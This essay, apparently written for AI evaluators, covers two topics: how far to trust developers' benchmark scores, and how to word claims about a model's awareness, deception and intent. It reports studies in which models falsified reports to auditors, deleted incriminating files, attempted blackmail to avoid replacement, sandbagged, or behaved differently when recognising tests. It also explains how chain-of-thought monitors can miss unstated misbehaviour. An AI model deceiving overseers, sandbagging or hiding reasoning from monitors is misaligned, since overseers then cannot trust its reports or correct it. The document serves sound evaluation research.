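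Differences in test conditions can change scores by much more than five points. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that a program that won a 2020 ARC-AGI competition scored 39% on public puzzles and 17% on unpublished ones. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch also cites MiniMax, a developer that reported a 23-point difference on one agentic test depending on the API format.

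Independent checks are often missing where these effects are greatest. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

### Methods that change between releases

Comparing a company's new model with its old one seems safer, because the same people ran both tests. But *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, by a writer who worked on OpenAI's own review of SWE-bench Verified, traces how the companies' methods for that benchmark have shifted:

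| Release | Method on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks, with a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, no planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on, average of 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 runs |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini onwards | 477 tasks, average of 4 runs where OpenAI gave details |
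| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, average of 10 runs |

Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it on average. Turning on reasoning changes what the test measures. Leaving out tasks is somewhere in between. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks has solved 334, so its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve.

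Scores can change on launch day. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra from September 3, 2026. The hallucination rate listed for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. All the FrontierMath percentages Forlini lists, including Astra's 97.6%, are consistent with a set of 41 problems. If the set had 41 problems, the ten-point fall was a difference of four problems.

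Some of the revisions favoured Anthropic. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, did not find late changes surprising but wanted companies to report what they had changed. An evaluator who cites a launch post should save a timestamped copy.

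The announcement also stated that scores were "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum raises scores even when the developer is honest. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 85% at each of six effort levels, and its developer runs 198 questions once at each level. Under Wang's statistical model, luck in answering has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the best of six runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the typical one. That difference would be enough to produce gaps like those Epoch found on GPQA.

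Scores for rival models in such announcements are checked even less directly. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly downloadable models. The developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports in 22 of them, and reran the other models under one setup in only eight. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

### How much to take off

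For a multiple-choice test with published settings, the evidence supports subtracting about one point from a developer's own score, which is small compared with the sampling error. Model M's 72% on 200 questions has an interval of 66% to 78%, so a reader who uses that interval hardly needs to adjust it because the developer ran the test. For an agentic test with an undescribed harness, ten points or more could be in doubt, whoever ran it. The size of the adjustment should therefore depend more on the type of test and the missing details than on whether the developer ran it.

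Both estimates come from benchmarks that outsiders can rerun, and developers know this when they publish. Agreement on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about a company's internal tests. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that Astra's system card gave barely any details of OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and left out even the number of questions. Readers can't correct a score like that by taking off a percentage, because they have no basis for choosing one. The same caution applies to unpublished scores that a developer shares with an evaluator.

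### What "verified" means on a leaderboard

ARC Prize began marking scores as "Verified" in November 2025 because self-reported scores used different data, prompts and other conditions. The mark means ARC Prize ran the system on hidden tasks. For commercial models, these are "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize has to send to the companies' APIs. Its testing policy sets data-retention terms for the companies, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that tasks exposed this way carry some risk of leaking. Only a separate, fully private set avoids that risk.

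ARC Prize also has a community leaderboard for outside submissions. Its *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard* calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design" and leaves them off the website. Submitters must publish code that others can run, so a reader can at least try to reproduce the result.

Other sites separate the two kinds of score less sharply:

| Where the score appears | Who ran the test | What a reader still has to check |
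|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, with the "Verified" mark | ARC Prize | Harness, effort level and whether customers can buy that version |
| Epoch's benchmarking hub, internal evaluations | Epoch, with documented settings | Whether the developer has seen the questions |
| Epoch's hub, external results | Another leaderboard or the original source | Who that source was, and its settings |
| Artificial Analysis, its own evaluations | Artificial Analysis, through an API | Fallback and the version of the index |
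| Model documentation on Hugging Face | Often the developer | Everything a system card would need to explain |

Epoch AI's charts can include scores from tests that Epoch didn't run. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind its overall capability index, and Epoch runs 13 of them itself. Of the 353 scores Donahue collected from Epoch's database, 177 were developer-reported. Before writing "according to Epoch", an evaluator should check where the score came from, and name the developer if the developer reported it.

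## What can a report say about a model's reasoning, awareness and intent?

An evaluator can check a developer's benchmark score by running the benchmark again, but can't check a claim like "the model knew it was being tested" the same way, because nobody observes knowledge or intention directly. The evaluator has to interpret the model's text and, sometimes, measurements from inside the network.

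The four labels are hard to apply to claims about a model's reasoning, awareness or intent. An evaluator can hardly label a claim that a model did not know something "directly verified", because researchers disagree about what would show this. "Observed through the interface" fits the words "this looks like a test" in a model's output, but not the knowledge a reader may infer from them. Even someone with the weights, who can measure internal activity exactly, still has to decide what it represents.

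A claim about a model's reasoning, awareness or intent is therefore "inferred" at every level of access. That label is accurate, but it covers both a guess from one odd transcript and a conclusion from a controlled experiment, so a report also has to describe the evidence behind the inference.

### One sentence at five levels of evidence

Suppose an evaluator tests Model M in 200 scenarios where the model could delete incriminating files. For each level of evidence, the table gives a sentence to use instead of "the model knew it was being tested". All the figures are invented.

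| Evidence | What the report can write | What this supports | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs differ between test and ordinary use | "Model M deleted the files in 1 of 200 scenarios that looked like tests and 14 of 200 that looked like ordinary work" | Something that differs between the two sets changes the model's behaviour | Any API user |
| A summarised chain of thought mentions a test | "The provider's summary of the reasoning mentioned a test in 60 of 200 runs" | The idea appeared in the summary | API users whose provider returns summaries |
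| The raw chain of thought mentions a test | "Model M wrote that the scenario might be a test in 90 of 200 runs" | The idea appeared in the text the model wrote before answering | Anyone running an open model; API users only if the developer returns the raw text |
| An internal representation correlates with test settings | "A classifier that read Model M's internal activity told test prompts from ordinary ones 85% of the time" | The model contains information that separates these two sets | People with the weights or access to internal activity |
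| Altering that representation changes behaviour | "When we suppressed this pattern, Model M deleted the files in 9 of 200 test scenarios instead of 1" | The pattern affects behaviour in these scenarios | The same people, if they can also alter the activity |

Any evaluator can compare a model's outputs in scenarios that look like tests and scenarios that look ordinary, but the two sets need careful matching. If the test-like scenarios are also longer or more dramatic, length or drama could explain the difference in outputs. Only the developer and its customers have records of real use, so an outsider has to invent the "ordinary" scenarios and is actually comparing obvious tests with less obvious ones.

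A model can also show evidence at one level and none at another. It may write nothing about a test even though its internal activity differs between tests and other prompts, or it may mention a test without changing its behavior.

### How much a chain of thought leaves out

When a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the mention is more informative if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines this property, faithfulness, as how closely the written steps match the model's actual reasoning mechanisms. Those mechanisms are hard to read, so researchers usually infer a faithfulness score by looking for inconsistent behaviour. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an argument that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

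For Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

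Young ran a similar test on 12 openly downloadable models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 runs with a written hint. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

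Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model behind the API may have changed since Anthropic's test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used different cues and reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The three studies reported 39%, 59% and 75% for models with the same name.

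The faithfulness rate also depends on how acknowledgements are judged. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, Young found a rate of 69.7% overall and 68.3% for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Young's second method used a keyword search that counted any matching mention, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. With this method, the rates were 82.6% overall and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. A report that gives a faithfulness rate should include the type of hint and the rule for counting an acknowledgement.

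Some answers would also have changed even without the hint. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ask how often models would fail to mention a hint by chance. Young's data allow a rough estimate. One of his hints contained no words and only moved the wrong answer to first place. Models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%.

Suppose 186 of the switches under each written hint were also unrelated to the hint, and none of them mentioned it. The weakest written hint told the model that it had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. It produced 650 switches, of which about 231 (35.5%) acknowledged the hint. Without the 186 chance switches, the rate would be

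231 / (650 − 186) ≈ 50%

The same correction would raise the rate for the strongest hint, which presented the answer as stolen from a database, only from 79% to 84%. The correction is crude, because moving an answer can itself influence a model, but it shows how much a weak hint's score can depend on the baseline.

### Raw text, summaries and final answers

Many API users never see the raw chain of thought. Young searched both the raw chains of thought and the final answers for words related to the hint. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so an evaluator who ran this search on the answers alone would have found no acknowledgements of the hint.

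Young did not test summaries. A summary may keep more than the final answer does, but an outsider can't tell how much without the raw text. If a developer gave an evaluator the summaries and raw text of a few hundred runs, the evaluator could publish how often the summary dropped a mention of a test. Until then, the lack of such a mention in a summary is very little evidence about whether the raw text contained one.

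An incomplete chain of thought can still help catch misconduct. Models in Young's study acknowledged the stolen answer more than twice as often as the claim about an earlier conversation. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor that looks for rule-breaking may therefore do better than an average faithfulness score suggests. But OpenAI has reported lower chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so evaluators shouldn't assume rates from older models still apply.

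### Apollo Research's two kinds of awareness

Before GPT-5's release, Apollo Research tested how often the model would secretly break rules or mislead people in 24 environments. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* separates two things that "knew it was being tested" could mean:

- Grader awareness: the model reasons about what the environment is for and what behaviour it rewards. This occurred in 48% of runs.
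- Alignment evaluation awareness: the model reasons that the environment is testing its honesty or ethics. This occurred in 14.4% of runs.

Apollo used another OpenAI model, o3, to classify the runs. A run counted if it contained at least one relevant passage. Both definitions refer to text, so anyone with the transcripts could apply them and dispute the result.

It is harder to show that awareness changed GPT-5's behaviour. GPT-5 showed alignment evaluation awareness in only 7.2% of the runs with covert actions, half the overall rate. In OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research took a similar pattern as a sign that GPT-5 behaved better when it recognised a test, but later withdrew that interpretation because differences between the environments explained the pattern.

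An invented example shows how this can happen. Environment A is obviously a test and offers little temptation, while environment B is realistic and tempting. Within each environment, awareness makes no difference to the rate of covert actions.

| | Aware runs | Covert actions | Unaware runs | Covert actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 800 | 8 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Environment B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
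| Both together | 900 | 28 (3%) | 1,100 | 182 (17%) |

The combined figures make it look as if awareness strongly reduces covert behaviour. In Apollo's real data, the combined correlation was tiny (r = −0.051 across 3,110 runs), so awareness accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in covert behaviour. Most environments showed no significant relationship, and in one, the aware runs contained more covert actions than the unaware runs.

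When Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception for one coding environment, the rate of covert actions there fell from 57% to 2.1%. Readers who saw only "GPT-5 deceived in 57% of runs" could not have known how much that figure depended on the definition.

Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. It had the same difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low deception rates may have been "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). As a next step, Apollo proposed varying how obviously the environments were tests, or inserting or suppressing thoughts about testing in the model's reasoning. An evaluator could vary the environments through an ordinary API.

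A developer can also decide that a model's awareness of being tested has made the results unreliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model's output described so many of these scenarios as tests that the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. Publishing the results with the share of runs that mentioned a test would have been more useful, because readers could then decide how far to discount them.

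### What happened when Anthropic suppressed signs of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments at both white-box levels. The main one used 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which give the model a chance to misbehave for its own benefit. Sonnet 4.5 described more than 80% of them as tests and took no misaligned actions.

The researchers then picked 14 directions in the model's internal activity that might relate to being tested. A direction is a pattern across many of the network's numbers. Ten came from a tool that splits the activity into features, which had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". To get each of the other four, the researchers subtracted the activity for one sentence from the activity for a contrasting sentence. For example, one sentence introduced a fictional scenario and the other introduced a real one. They then suppressed each of the 14 directions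 while the model worked through the scenarios.

Suppressing any of the 14 features made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, such as deleting incriminating files, in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though most had smaller effects or none. When the researchers disturbed ten random features with the same strength as a control, mentions of tests fell less and misaligned actions stayed at zero.

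The control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have caused the misbehaviour, but other explanations remain. A direction might represent ethics as well as testing, although Anthropic considered this less likely because the sentence pairs did not mention good or bad behaviour. The disturbance may also have damaged the model's reasoning, since in one example the altered model deleted files without writing any reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic also notes that recognising a test could remind a model of its ethical principles, which would explain the effect without strategic deception.

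The effect also varied between tests. Suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. Even the altered Sonnet 4.5 did no worse on the honeypots than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them.

Anthropic also checked whether four of the features predicted behaviour when nobody altered them. From 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model, it examined those that did not mention a test. The features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. Altering a feature can evidently change behaviour even if the feature explains little of the ordinary variation between runs.

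Transformer's headline, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, is much simpler than these results. An evaluator could instead write, "Suppressing some internal patterns related to testing raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned actions from 0% to at most 9% in 100 artificial scenarios." Readers would then know what the researchers did and how much the behaviour changed.

### Reading words that the model has not written

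In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method for finding representations that a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in activity at one layer of the network would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word:

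J = average of ∂(final-layer activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

J is averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying J by the activity at one point in a new text, then applying the model's usual output step, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that this activity would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging is important because a J computed from a single text would also give high scores to words that fit only that text.

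Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Before the model had written anything, the top words included "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

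| | Ordinary model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that mentioned a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs with attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

If the runs were independent, the 7% would have a 95% interval of about 4% to 12%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the runs used only six versions of one scenario. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons. The experiment therefore supports the claim that representations of fiction or testing were one cause of the refusals in this scenario, but not the only one.

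The words that the lens shows still need interpretation. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about something while copying a sentence, "damn" ranked highly in 82% of trials. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was monitoring its own thinking. They had not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction itself, produced the word, so it may not reflect annoyance at having failed. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and some behaviour may bypass these representations.

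Results for other Claude models vary. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Suppressing these representations in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model might be easier to misuse in practice than in tests, or that checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

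thezvi also reports Anthropic's finding that suppression reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about tests but often had little effect on awareness it did not put into words. The fall from 71% to 3% in the blackmail experiment should be read with the same caution, because a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still represent them.

An outside evaluator with only API access can't repeat any of these experiments on a closed Claude model. In a report, their results are therefore developer-stated, even if the experiments were well controlled. Anyone can try the lens on an open model, but the result would apply only to that model.

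### The case against "knows" and "pretends"

Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at UK AISI, think evaluators use mental language too freely. They compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers thought she had invented the phrase. But they had not measured how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

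Summerfield and colleagues see a similar lack of controls in AI research. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This could just show that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut itself down. If the model wavers, they may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield's team suggests a harmless comparison in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown result is not evidence of a drive to survive.

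Summerfield and colleagues also object to the claim that models "know" when someone is evaluating them. The study behind that claim showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation, and the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an image classifier that can tell indoor photos from outdoor ones, which nobody would take as evidence that it knows whether its own computer is indoors. They also question the word "pretending", which one Anthropic-led preprint uses 137 times, because it implies a real identity behind the role, and a model can take on many.

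The criticism of "know" is convincing for that study. It is weaker when a model calls its situation a test and behaves differently after researchers suppress the related activity. Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the critique, include the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. The experiments rule out some of the more mundane explanations, but they don't settle whether "know" is the right word.

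### The case for "intends"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of such language in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone playing a chess computer can predict its moves without knowing its code, by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett argues that words such as "wants" and "intends" are justified when they predict behaviour well, which they can do much more briefly than a description of the mechanism.

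This brevity is useful to a security team. A team that reads "the agent intends to hide the error" has reason to expect altered logs and misleading answers, which it would not learn from "the agent wrote a false number." Summerfield and colleagues cite Dennett's stance as a habit that can mislead researchers, but accept that mental terms can be part of a reasonable description.

One of Apollo's tests shows how to check whether the word "intended" predicts anything. GPT-5 had to report measurements to an auditor, and bad readings could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. With a strongly worded goal, it reported a false value in 21% of runs and repeated the falsehood under questioning in 18%. The claim that GPT-5 intended to mislead the auditor would have predicted the repetition, but so would the simpler explanation that models tend to stay consistent with what they have already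 written.

An evaluator could test whether a model intended to mislead or was only being consistent. The evaluator would give the model a false reading from a faulty instrument, then reveal the fault before the auditor asks. If the model corrects that reading but defends figures it made up, "intended to mislead" predicts its behavior better than consistency does. If it defends both equally, the evaluator should drop the word "intended". The sentence reporting the behavior should also state the test conditions, because GPT-5 reported a false value in only 3% of runs when given a weaker goal.

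Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI anticipate several replies from researchers who use stronger language. One is that the chains of thought plainly show models planning to scheme. The team accepts that this text is suggestive but points out that it may reflect only part of the reasoning. Another is that a single example matters when the worst case is catastrophic. Both sides have a point, but about different claims. One blackmail attempt is enough to support "this model can attempt blackmail in this scenario" but far from enough to support "this model is inclined to blackmail people".

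### Tie each mental word to a check

A reasonable compromise is to keep the mental word but define it by something that others can observe. Apollo did this for awareness. For Model M, an evaluator could define the common terms like this:

| Word | Criterion | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Aware of the test" | The raw chain of thought states that the scenario may be a test | The model writes the same about ordinary requests equally often |
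| "Deceives" | The model tells the user something false after stating the truth in its reasoning | It gives the same false answer when it has nothing to gain |
| "Sandbags" | Its score falls when the prompt says that a high score will have unwelcome consequences | An irrelevant sentence of the same length lowers the score as much |
| "Intends to do X" | It tries other ways to achieve X when the evaluator blocks the first | It does so only when the prompt tells it to achieve X at all costs |

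The criterion for "deceives" follows Summerfield and colleagues' point that deception requires both a false statement and an accurate private representation of the facts. Without the requirement for an accurate representation, an ordinary mistake would count as deception.

Readers may forget these definitions and take the words in their everyday sense, so the main finding should include the criterion, as in "Model M stated in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test in 90 of 200 runs". A criterion based on text can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a developer trained Model M not to mention tests, its "awareness" would fall to zero under the definition in the table, even if its behaviour still depended on recognising tests.

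### No sign of sandbagging

The compromise fails when an evaluator finds no written plan to underperform, because a model that sandbags without writing about it would pass. Such a plan is good evidence that a model may be sandbagging, but its absence is evidence against sandbagging only if the method would probably have found one.

METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise its tasks as tests. It found no sign of sandbagging, but added that "it is not clear that we would find direct evidence if it was happening". METR's staff read 30 transcripts, all from scenarios about blackmail, leaks and murder rather than tests of ability. The remaining evidence is the 51 transcripts screened by METR's monitor, which detected 79% of artificial examples.

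Suppose the model sandbags in a share r of runs, and its chain of thought reveals this in a share v of those. If the monitor works as well on real cases as on artificial ones, the chance that it catches nothing is

(1 − 0.79 × v × r)⁵¹

If the model always reveals its sandbagging (v = 1), the chance of catching nothing falls to 5% when r is about 7%, so a clean result would be good evidence that the model sandbags in no more than about 7% of runs. If the model reveals it only a quarter of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, that limit rises to about 29%. If the model never reveals it, the search will catch nothing however often the model sandbags, so a clean result is no evidence against sandbagging.

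METR had some evidence that did not depend on this search. The model's results fitted the trend from earlier models, and the model seemed too unreliable on long tasks to carry out sophisticated sabotage. METR judged serious tampering unlikely based on this evidence and OpenAI's assurance about training, but it called its evidence weak, which seems right.

A finding of no faults is more informative if researchers have also tested their method on models with known faults. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on a model that other researchers had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly for the cheating model but almost never did for a comparison model. The lens therefore detected the fault on coding prompts, but it found no sign of it on prompts unrelated to coding, so an evaluator who had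 tried only those would have missed it.

An evaluator with API access to a closed model usually cannot test its search on a copy known to have the fault. For Model M, it could write: "We found no mention of deliberate underperformance in the provider's summaries of 200 runs. We do not know whether the summaries would mention it, so we can conclude little from this result about whether Model M underperformed on purpose."
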